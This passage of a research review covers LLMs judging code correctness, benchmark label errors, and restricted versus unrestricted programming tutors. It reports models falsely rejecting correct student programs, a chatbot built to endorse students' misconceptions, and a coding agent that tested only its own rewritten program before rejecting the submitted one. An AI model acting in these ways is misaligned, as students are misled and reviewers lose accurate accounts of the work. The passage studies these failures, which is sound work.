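| Average of the three | 41.9% | 51.0% | 60.7% |

False acceptance fell from 11.5% to 7.9% between the shortest and longest prompts, so the models mostly became stricter. There was little sign that they got better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. GPT-4o changed the most. Its false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 26.2% to 73.2%, while Gemini's rose from 25.6% to 34.1%.

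All three prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to influence it. The request alone seems to have made the models stricter. Jin and Chen suggest that being asked to justify and repair a program leads a model to assume something is wrong with it.

Nearly half (48.2%) of the reasons given in 4,190 false rejections were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without an input that would show it. Another 14.1% were based on requirements the task did not contain, 13.2% were claims of mistakes at boundaries, such as `<` where `<=` was needed, and 11.7% were based on misreadings of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. GPT-4o sometimes rejected a program and then wrote an explanation that supported accepting it.

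The exact rates are not very stable. When Jin and Chen reran the longest prompt for a later experiment, Gemini's false rejection rate on HumanEval was 25.0%, slightly below its original rate with the shortest prompt.

### A replication that checked the labels

Farrag repeated the study in November 2026 with six newer models and the original programs and prompts, but first checked whether the programs labelled correct really were correct.

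The benchmark's own tests had not caught the mistakes, partly because the MBPP tests never ran. For `average_positive`, a test in the same form would look like this:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([2, 4, -6]) == 3
    assert candidate([2, 4]) == 3
    assert candidate([5, -1]) == 5
```

This code only defines `check`. The released files contained no line calling `check(average_positive)`, so Python never ran the assertions, and every MBPP program that loaded passed, including 252 of the buggy ones. Once Farrag added the call, no buggy program passed, and 26 of the 533 supposedly correct entries failed.

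Those 533 entries covered only 91 different tasks, so the same program could count against a model several times. Eight faulty MBPP programs labelled correct accounted for 46 entries. On HumanEval, 17 programs labelled correct failed a stronger set of tests. More than half of the distinct MBPP programs labelled buggy did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompts told models to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of them matched a program that the benchmark treated as correct.

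After removing programs whose labels failed this audit, and adding Java translations of the HumanEval programs, Farrag had 424 correct and 612 buggy programs. False rejection on this audited set was much lower than in the original study:

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 18.4% |
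| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 14.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 11.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| All six | 10.6% | 16.0% |

The longer prompt still made every model stricter. False acceptance hardly changed, at 1.0% with the shortest prompt and 0.8% with the longest.

Even the audited labels contained many errors. Farrag next checked the programs that models had rejected against the written requirements, looking for valid inputs on which the programs failed. This revealed faults in 79 of the 424 programs that had passed the audit. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the program labeled correct returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Many of the Java translations had faults that the Python originals lacked, such as numbers too large for Java's integer type.

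With these labels corrected, the models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and fix. The increase was 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.2), so the effect Jin and Chen found is real but much smaller for these models than it appeared from the original figures.

### How much of the apparent hallucination was benchmark error

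The false rejection rates fell in several steps:

| Models and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The largest drop, from 60.7% to 20.3%, occurred with the labels unchanged. The models, their settings and the software around them all changed at once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from better models.

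The effect of the labels is clearer in the last step. In the audited results, models rejected supposedly correct programs 406 times with a fix that software could extract. Only 121 of these rejections concerned programs that still counted as correct at the end, so about 70% of the apparent false alarms were about programs with a real fault. Farrag went through the rejected programs and found faults in 39 of them. At least one model had named the fault in 29 of those 39.

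The original 60.7% was probably too high for the same reason, but nobody has rescored the original answers. Some of the "logic errors" that Jin and Chen classified as imaginary may also have been real, since their classification assumed the labels were correct.

The corrected rates may be slightly too low. Farrag concentrated on programs that models had rejected, so a faulty program that every model accepted could easily still be counted as correct. The rates also depend on whether a program is considered faulty if it fails only at numeric limits, for example when an integer overflows. If such programs count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%. An introductory course would probably count them as correct, because few teachers would reject a beginner's program for failing on numbers in the billions.

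Other benchmarks have similar problems. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, began with 460 Java and Python tasks and discarded 86. In 59 of these, the reference solution failed its own tests. In the other 27, a function that did nothing useful passed the tests.

Label errors can also make models look too lenient. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested models on code that describes computer chips. Six of the 120 designs labeled buggy failed only because of how the simulator handled timing, and these six accounted for half of the bugs that models appeared to miss.

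### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking for an explanation has a different effect if the explanation comes before the verdict. Mahmud gave 12 models 114 pairs of chip designs, with the six doubtful pairs removed. Eleven models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but false rejections of correct designs ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. The standard prompt asked for a verdict followed by a short reason. In 15 replies, the model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion.

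Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average for three models that had been answering briefly. Telling them to trace the logic step by step but still give the verdict first made their answers three times as long and slightly less accurate. With both changes, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mainly because it rejected fewer correct designs. Models that already reasoned at length before answering gained little.

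Asking the same model several times did not help. In tests with three models, 93% to 94% of designs received the same verdict all five times, so most of the mistakes were systematic.

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) had earlier tested two similar prompts, neither of which asked for a fix. One told the model to list the task's requirements and check each one. The other told it to describe what the program should do and what it actually did, then compare the two. On HumanEval, the comparison prompt cut GPT-4o's false rejection rate from 47.6% to 14.6%.

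Each prompt led to fewer false rejections than the plain yes-or-no question in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. But the checklist raised GPT-4o's false rejection rate on MBPP from 36.3% to 51.7%. The experiment included only programs labelled correct, so it could not show whether the gentler prompts made models miss more bugs.

### Showing the model test results

Another way to prevent false rejections is to run the program and tell the model what happened. Farrag tested this by adding a block of results to the longest prompt. For each example in the task description, the block gave the value the program returned, the expected value and whether they matched. For a correct version of `average_positive`, it might show that the program returned 3 for `[2, 4, -6]`, as expected.

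On the audited labels, false rejection fell by 1.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.7. On the corrected labels it fell by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The results changed 96 rejections of correct programs to acceptances, but also changed 57 acceptances to rejections. False acceptance fell by half a point.

Such examples may add little because a capable model can often work out what a short program returns for them. Most of its objections will probably concern other inputs anyway. Most importantly, the results are only text in the prompt, and the model can discount them.

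If running the program contradicts a specific claim in the model's reply, software can withhold the reply, however confident the model was. Evidence that has little effect when added to the prompt can therefore still block a false answer when used in an execution check.

Including test results in the prompt can greatly reduce false fault reports when the results settle whether the code is correct. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six models review 122 changes an AI agent had made to real software projects. With organised but unchecked notes about possible problems, GPT-4.1 rejected 62% of the acceptable changes. With the official test results, it judged all 122 changes correctly. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 75% of the acceptable changes with the notes and none with the test results.

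These official tests also determined the labels, so the prompt effectively contained the answer. Even then, Qwen 2.5 72B rejected 47% of the acceptable changes. In a related test, some small models wrote that the official tests had failed when the evidence they were given showed a pass. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend letting software act directly on a clear result instead of asking a small model to read it.

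When automatic checks, including tests written by a model, replaced the official tests, the system rejected 66% of acceptable changes. In 19 of the 21 false rejections, the checks were inconclusive and an 8-billion-parameter model decided. A course with a reference solution is better off because it can discard bad generated tests before relying on them.

### Using the model's own fix as evidence

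If a model rejects a program and supplies a fix, software can compare the two. Jin and Chen call this a fix-guided verification filter. It runs the original program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that another model generates from the task description. The result determines whether the rejection stands:

| What happens | Final verdict |
|---|---|
| Both pass and give the same outputs | Accept: the fix changed nothing that matters |
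| The original passes and the fix fails | Accept: the fix made the program worse |
| The original fails and the fix passes | Reject: the fix repaired a real fault |
| Both fail | Go back to the benchmark's tests, and ask the model again up to twice; if still unresolved, reject |

Suppose the model reports that a correct `average_positive` skips the last element, and it rewrites the loop to use list positions. The new version returns the same results as the old one, so the filter overturns the rejection.

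In the original study, the filter cut average false rejection from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptance rose slightly in most cases. The MBPP figures are doubtful because they depend on tests that never run, and a fix cannot fail such tests.

Farrag found a smaller effect. The six newer models rejected audited correct Python programs 195 times, and the filter overturned 62 of these rejections, or 32%. In 39 cases the fix behaved identically to the original, and in 23 it failed where the original worked. The filter lowered the false rejection rate from 12.5% to 8.6% but raised the false acceptance rate from 0.8% to 1.2%.

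Many of the rejections that the filter did not overturn were justified. In 82 cases, the fix and the original gave different outputs for some generated input. When Farrag checked these inputs against the task description, the description supported the fix in 57 cases and the original in only two. The filter overturned 30 of the 58 rejections of programs that still counted as correct after such checks.

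The filter does not need a large set of hidden tests. Its false rejection rate was also 8.6% when it used only the examples in the task description, both as tests and as the guide for generating inputs. This is encouraging for tutors, although an instructor with a reference solution can compare the student's program with it directly. The filter checks only the verdict, so if the student's program is buggy and the fix works, the student still gets the model's explanation unchecked.

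That explanation can be wrong even when the verdict is right. Mahmud found that Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy chip designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. The newer models that Farrag tested did far better, with other models judging that 99.5% of their explanations for buggy programs identified the planted bug.

### When the fix breaks a working program

A false rejection does more harm if the student applies the fix. Of the 406 fixes to programs in the audited correct set, 50 failed the tests and 21 did not run, so 17.5% broke the program. Some changed the function's name or return type, and four imported an unavailable package.

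The share rises to 28.9% on the corrected labels, or 35 of 121 fixes. The confidence interval is wide, from 14% to 44%, because these fixes cover only 57 programs. The other fixes in the larger group were for programs with a real fault, and they were more likely to pass. Of the fixes for buggy programs that the models correctly rejected, 93.1% passed the available tests, and 85.1% passed on the two benchmarks with the strongest tests.

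A tutor can catch many of the harmful fixes by running the course's tests on them before showing them to the student. Giving the model permission to run code does not guarantee this kind of check. In an exploratory experiment, Farrag had OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review 143 correct and 157 buggy HumanEval programs, with the option to run Python. It accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 26 of the correct ones, or 18.2% by the audited labels. The six models without tools rejected an average of 8.8% of correct programs on the same benchmark.

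The agent ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews and rejected the program in all of them. In 168 of those reviews, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. It ran the submitted program as given only once. Testing the corrected version can show that it works, but not that the submitted program was broken.

The experiment does not show that access to Python caused the extra rejections, because the agent also used a different model. GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, had a similar rate of 16.8% without tools.

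### How many warnings are false

The false rejection rate does not directly tell a student how likely a warning is to be wrong. That also depends on how many of the submitted programs are buggy. If p is the share of buggy programs, r the false rejection rate and a the false acceptance rate, then

share of warnings that are false = (1 − p) · r / [ (1 − p) · r + p · (1 − a) ]

On the corrected labels, a tutor that always gives an explanation and a fix wrongly flags 5.9% of correct programs (r) and misses 0.8% of buggy ones (a). If it checked 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, it would wrongly flag 90 × 0.059 = 5.3 correct programs and rightly flag 10 × 0.992 = 9.9 buggy ones. About 35% of its warnings would therefore be false, even though it misjudges only about 6% of correct programs.

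If 90 of the 100 programs are buggy, the same tutor wrongly flags 10 × 0.059 = 0.6 programs and rightly flags 89.3. Fewer than 1% of its warnings are false. The table gives the results for both prompts and both sets of labels:

| Prompt and labels | False warnings, 10 buggy | Share of all warnings | False warnings, 90 buggy | Share of all warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, corrected labels | 3.3 | 25% | 0.4 | 0.4% |
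| Explanation and fix, corrected labels | 5.3 | 35% | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| Verdict only, audited labels | 9.5 | 49% | 1.1 | 1.2% |
| Explanation and fix, audited labels | 14.4 | 59% | 1.6 | 1.8% |

A tutor that students consult only after failing a test is close to the case with 90 buggy programs, while one that comments on every final submission may be closer to the case with 10. The same model could seem reliable in the first setting but raise many false alarms in the second.

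These figures count programs, not individual statements. A reply about a buggy program can identify the real bug and add an imaginary one, so a low share of false warnings does not rule out results like the Finnish study's, where 48% of replies about faulty programs reported a non-existent issue.

Running the course's tests first would make the tutor much less likely to report faults in correct programs. Suppose the tests pass all 90 correct programs and catch 8 of the 10 buggy ones. If the tutor looks for faults only in programs that fail, it reviews just those 8 and cannot reject a correct one. It also misses the two buggy programs that pass, so this approach depends on thorough tests.

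### Beginners' programs are different

Most of these rates come from short benchmark functions, many of them tidy solutions by experienced programmers. Beginners' programs are often longer than necessary, with odd names and leftover lines, and models probably reject correct ones more often.

Crupi and colleagues took functions that GPT-4 Turbo had correctly accepted and made small changes that did not affect their behavior, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, renaming a variable or adding an unused line. GPT-4 Turbo then rejected 21% of the Java versions and 36% of the Python ones. It also rejected 47% of the correct human-written Java functions, compared with 28% of all correct Java functions in the study. This comparison is not quite fair, because the correct model-written functions were for tasks a model could solve, which were probably easier.

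Models can also mistake a beginner's style for a misunderstanding. *McMining* (2025) tested whether models could identify misconceptions from students' code. On correct programs, the models sometimes reported a misconception because the code stepped through a list by hand instead of using Python's `enumerate` or a list comprehension, features the student may not have learned yet.

The models that Crupi and colleagues tested are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current tutors, but the kinds of mistake they made are still informative. The researchers examined 120 false rejections, 15 from each of eight models. The most common cause, at 33%, was hallucination, where the model criticised statements that were not in the function or reported that something was missing when it was there. In another 19%, the model misunderstood the code.

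A less common mistake was to object to names that the function used but did not define, even though some of them belonged to Java's standard library. In those cases the model treated a real function as missing, which is the reverse of inventing one. Checking the name against a list of Java's standard classes and methods can refute such an objection without running the student's program.

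## How students respond to wrong advice and to restricted tutors

When false advice gets past a tutor's checks, only the student can catch it. Students can't tell from a general warning like CodeHelp's which answers to distrust, so whether they catch the error depends largely on how well they can judge the answer themselves.

### Judging feedback from GPT-4 Turbo

*Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* describes a small test of this with 11 first-year computer science students at the University of Barcelona. The researchers sent them four programs, each with feedback from GPT-4 Turbo. Two programs were meant to check whether any rotation of a string is a palindrome, and two were meant to compress a string, turning `AAABB` into `A3B2`. Students said whether the feedback identified real errors and how they had decided. If they believed the feedback, they also rated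 its usefulness from 1 to 5. They knew a program might contain no errors and had no time limit. The researchers received 40 judgements.

| Program and feedback | Students who believed the feedback | Correct judgements | Average usefulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palindromes: faulty program, correct feedback | 11 of 11 | 100% | 4.4 |
| Palindromes: faulty program, wrong feedback | 3 of 9 | 66.7% | 4.0 |
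| Compression: faulty program, feedback found some of the errors | 5 of 10 | 50.0% | 3.0 |
| Compression: correct program, feedback reported non-existent issues | 6 of 10 | 40.0% | 3.7 |

Students believed wrong feedback in 9 of 19 cases and rejected correct feedback in 5 of 21. They did best on a very simple program with a single error. In the last case, most of them believed a program had faults when it had none.

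Many of the students who judged the feedback correctly had tested it by running the code, which is a manual execution check. The paper does not report how many did this or how often it led to the right answer. Other students judged the feedback by how it looked. Some found wrong feedback "perfect", while others distrusted feedback because it was confusing or contained no code. When a tutor is not allowed to give code, students may therefore take the missing code as a sign that the feedback is wrong.

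With so few students and only two pieces of wrong feedback, the percentages are rough. The students also knew they were judging the feedback, so they were probably more alert than someone trying to finish homework. But a student may know their own program better than one supplied by a researcher.

The researchers also counted non-existent issues in feedback on 238 faulty programs from five exercises. Their published percentages cover only the replies that raised an issue unrelated to the program's failure. Multiplying them by the share of replies that raised such an issue gives the rate for all the feedback:

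| Exercise | GPT-3.5 Turbo: share of replies with unrelated issues | GPT-4 Turbo: same | GPT-3.5 Turbo: share of all replies | GPT-4 Turbo: same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated palindromes | 85.7% | 61.3% | 10% | 32% |
| String compression | 88.3% | 38.7% | 26% | 20% |
| Counting ones in a sorted list | 93.8% | 78.9% | 38% | 38% |
| Rearranging a list | 87.5% | 65.2% | 31% | 33% |
| Pairs with a given sum | 66.7% | 93.3% | 18% | 42% |

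Across all the feedback, GPT-4 Turbo reported non-existent issues in about 32% of replies, compared with 24% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because it raised unrelated issues more often. GPT-3.5 Turbo also had fewer chances to report a non-existent issue on the palindrome exercise, where it accepted more than half of the faulty programs as correct. The published percentages still make GPT-4 Turbo look better on four of the five exercises.

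### Errors that tell students what they want to hear

A mistake in the student's favour is especially hard to notice. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues studied an automatic grader in an introductory Python course at the University of Illinois. Students explained in plain English what a piece of code did, and the grader marked each explanation right or wrong. The grader was a simple statistical program, not a language model, and about 87% of its marks were correct. Students also saw sample answers after each mark.

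The researchers analysed results from 29 students they interviewed and 36 who took an online survey. To produce more errors, they had the software always mark some questions right and others wrong. Students later answered a slightly altered version of each question, for example with `<` changed to `>`.

| Student's answer and the mark | Judged own answer accurately (interview / survey) | Answered the later version correctly (interview / survey) |
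|---|---|---|
| Right, marked right | 98% / 100% | 78% / 77% |
| Right, marked wrong | 78% / 53% | 73% / 32% |
| Wrong, marked wrong | 68% / 77% | 37% / 32% |
| Wrong, marked right | 32% / 4% | 28% / 10% |

The 4% is probably too low. Survey students had to press a button to report a grading mistake, and 17 of the 36 later said they had not reported every mistake they noticed. Even when interviewers asked each student directly, students recognised only about a third of the wrong answers the software had marked right. Many skimmed or skipped the sample answers after a good mark. Stronger students noticed these errors less often than weaker ones, possibly because they were more confident in their answers.

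After adjusting for factors such as the question and the student's confidence, Li and colleagues found that marking wrong answers right harmed learning. Marking right answers wrong harmed learning only in the survey, which included just 19 such cases. The researchers suspect that having to explain their thinking protected the interviewees. When students were harmed by having a right answer marked wrong, it was often because they reworded a good explanation until it was too vague to count as correct.

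A programming tutor that approves `average_positive` with the wrong divisor is giving the equivalent of an undeserved good mark. The newer models in the last section rarely approved buggy programs, but a tutor can also reinforce a mistake by agreeing with a student's mistaken diagnosis. If a student writes, "I think my loop skips the last element," the easiest reply is to agree and suggest a new loop.

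Researchers call this tendency to agree "sycophancy." In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested its effects on 24 students who knew basic machine learning. Each student tried to improve two model-training programs, using a different chatbot for each. The researchers had planted four errors in each program, such as failing to shuffle the data before splitting it.

Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received notes on the student's misconceptions, written by another model that had the solutions. The first chatbot endorsed the misconceptions, and the second corrected them. With the first chatbot, students corrected fewer of their false beliefs and did significantly worse on the task. They relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions, compared with 3% for the second. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

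These figures show that a student's satisfaction can be a poor guide to the quality of the advice. They do not measure how often an ordinary tutor agrees with mistakes, because Bo and colleagues deliberately made one chatbot do so.

### Learning from feedback that is wrong

The most direct experiment on hallucinated feedback comes from mathematics. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, each of which worked on twelve problems. One group received accurate feedback from a language model, another received feedback with errors in half of the cases, a third received feedback that always contained errors, and the fourth received no feedback.

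Learners who always received wrong feedback improved significantly more than those who received none, as did learners who always received accurate feedback. The group given wrong feedback also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and so thought harder about the feedback. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback, but prior knowledge did not significantly change how the feedback affected learning.

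Hallucinations may still be harmful. The group with errors in half of its feedback did not improve significantly more than the group with none. That could be chance, but feedback that is sometimes right may also be harder to learn from, because a student can't distrust all of it. A programming tutor is much closer to this mixed case than to one that is always wrong. The experiment also measured only short-term learning, and the published summary is inconsistent about whether learners found the erroneous feedback more useful or less.

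Asking students whether hallucinations have harmed them is even less informative, because a student who believed a false statement and never found out would say no. In *Relying on LLMs*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 computer science students in China. Nine had met hallucinations while using language models to study, but none felt misled, because they knew about the problem and stayed alert.

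Students in another course were less confident. *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 248 students who could use an unrestricted GPT-based assistant in an introductory Python course in Japan. One student worried that people who don't think first "might absorb wrong information without noticing". The researchers rated a sample of the assistant's replies and judged 94.1% correct during debugging, but only 80.0% correct when students asked for corrected code. The published percentages imply only about 30 such requests. The assistant often made needless changes, some of which broke working code. Students suggested that it should flag doubtful statements and automatically run its code in a sandbox.

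### A randomised trial of four restricted tutors

Restrictions meant partly to protect students can also make a tutor tiresome to use. Eastwood and colleagues tested four versions of a tutor based on GPT-4o in an introductory Python course at a large American university. Two "direct" versions gave short explanations without complete solutions, and two "Socratic" versions guided students only through questions. One version of each style had the exercise text and the student's current code in its prompt, while the other had only the conversation.

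Students had to write a function that recognised prime numbers, repair one that looked for repeated values, and repair another that added up the values around a cell in a 10×10 grid but crashed near the edges. The researchers gave the functions meaningless names so that a tutor without the exercise text could not guess the task from the name. Students could run their code against ten tests per exercise, and they received a little extra credit for taking part.

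After the exercises, students rated their tutor from 1 to 5. They also looked again at the faulty grid function and explained the error and their fix. The researchers used these explanations to judge the students' understanding.

| Tutor | Students | "Helped me complete the tasks" | Messages per exercise | Average message length | Full understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, with exercise and code | 37 | 4.27 | 4.1 | 81 characters | 67% |
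| Direct, without them | 32 | 4.16 | 4.7 | 126 characters | 61% |
| Socratic, with exercise and code | 30 | 3.53 | 5.1 | 54 characters | 48% |
| Socratic, without them | 33 | 4.12 | 11.1 | 69 characters | 50% |

Ratings for task completion differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.007) and were lowest for the Socratic tutor with full context. One possible explanation, which the trial did not test, is that students find questions more annoying when the tutor can already see their code. Without that context, a question such as "What does your function do now?" at least asks for information the tutor lacks.

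The number and length of messages also differed significantly. Conversations with the Socratic tutor without context took about twice as many messages as those with any other version. There were no significant differences in students' understanding of the grid function or in their ratings for correct information, stress and help with understanding the exercises. The direct groups' better understanding therefore only hints that they learned more. The number of exercises solved could not differ much between tutors, because 128 of the 132 students solved all three.

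Twenty students (15%) said they had also used another chatbot. The share was 23% (7 of 30) in the group with the Socratic tutor and full context, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.48). If the true rates were 23% and 13%, a trial would need roughly 200 students in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Most of the twenty said they had switched because the tutor gave too little help. Four complained of going in circles, and two said the tutor forgot context. One student who used the Socratic tutor with full context called it "super rigid".

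The figure for outside use may be too low because Eastwood and colleagues excluded students who never used the assigned tutor, including any who went straight to ChatGPT. Only 132 of the 254 students who signed up remained in the analysis. Every version of the tutor withheld complete solutions, so the trial compares restricted tutors with each other, not with an unrestricted one.

### A button that turns the restrictions off

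Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, let students choose whether to see solution code. In a large C programming course in Australasia, 885 students worked on much the same three exercises with a tutor that explained concepts but did not write code. Once they had started a conversation, they could press "See Solution" for an answer that included the code. The instructors told them they were free to use it.

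Half of the students pressed the button for at least one exercise, and 14% did so for all three. The share who pressed it ranged from 17% for finding repeated values to 39% for prime numbers. The instructions for the prime number exercise told students to start by asking the tutor to write the function, which it would refuse to do. This may have encouraged some of them to press the button.

Students who viewed all three solutions averaged 66 on the course's supervised exams, compared with 72 or 73 for the others. Students in the bottom quarter of the class were twice as likely to view all three as students in the top quarter. Weaker students also started later, but starting late did not make students more likely to use the button. The study can't show whether viewing solutions hurt exam results or students who were already struggling needed more help.

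Many students used the button for reasons beyond copying. Some worked backwards from the solution or compared it with their own, while others were stuck, short of time or curious. One admitted to being lazy, and another asked the instructors not to offer "the option to be lazy". Students who avoided the button often said they wanted to solve the problem themselves or that the restricted tutor had helped enough. Some felt using the button would be cheating, even though the course allowed it.

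The button changed both the restrictions and the information the tutor received. The restricted tutor did not receive the exercise text, because the designers wanted students to practise describing their problem, but the prompt for the solution included it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have encouraged students to press the button.

### Why instructors still want restrictions

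Instructors know that students can get around a restricted tutor. Lin and colleagues also interviewed six instructors. Five wanted restrictions on by default for essay writing and for quizzes, including programming quizzes. The instructors were more lenient about large programming projects, where some saw skilful use of AI as part of the job. All six approved of students getting the right answer from a model after attempting a quiz themselves.

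Two of the six students who discussed general quizzes said they would switch models if theirs refused to give answers, as did three of the nine who discussed programming projects. The group was small, and the students were describing what they would do rather than what they had done.

One instructor argued against letting students choose a "study mode", because those who want to learn will engage in any mode and the rest will switch to a model that gives answers. The same argument also weakens the case for default restrictions when students can easily open another chatbot. The instructors therefore suggested ways to keep students from leaving, such as encouragement, points for answering the tutor's questions, and a promise to reveal the solution at the end. The study did not test these ideas.

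### The dispute over restrictions

Supporters of restrictions claim that students learn more by doing the work themselves and that a tutor that writes less has fewer chances to be wrong. Some evidence supports the claim about learning. Eastwood and colleagues cite a study by Tran and colleagues in which slower, question-based tutoring led to larger gains, particularly for students who knew less at the start. Two other studies don't show what restrictions add, because PROGFEED compared hints with no AI help and EduGuard's ten-student pilot compared two restricted tutors.

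The claim about errors is mostly inference. Four of the students Lin and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a model can hallucinate even when it only asks questions, though they expected this to happen less often. If a student's loop doesn't skip the last element, asking "Why does your loop skip the last element?" reveals no code but makes the same false claim as a direct reply would. Neither the randomised trial nor the study of the button counted false statements with and without restrictions.

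Critics reply that a frustrating tutor drives students to chatbots that the instructor can neither monitor nor check. Students do have alternatives. Ma and colleagues report that the share of students in the Japanese course who said at the start that they already used AI rose from 36.8% in 2023 to 91.7% in 2025. Researchers have found lower ratings for one Socratic tutor and some use of outside chatbots, but have not established that stricter tutors cause more students to leave. Low ratings are also weak evidence of bad teaching. Eastwood and colleagues describe earlier work by Ahmed and colleagues in which students found Socratic hints less helpful and less accurate than other feedback, although experts viewed the hints more favourably.

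These studies also don't show that students who leave the course's tutor for an outside chatbot get worse advice. The chatbot may run a newer and more accurate model, but it usually lacks the instructor's tests, reference solution and list of taught topics unless the student pastes them in.

One compromise is to relax the restrictions as a student struggles. Kapoor and colleagues suggest releasing a solution after a student has been stuck for a long time, and Eastwood and colleagues suggest moving from questions to direct explanations. Neither team has tested its proposal. Released solutions would still need to be tested for correctness, because the "See Solution" button passed on the model's answer unchanged, and one student complained that the solution "wasn't always accurate".
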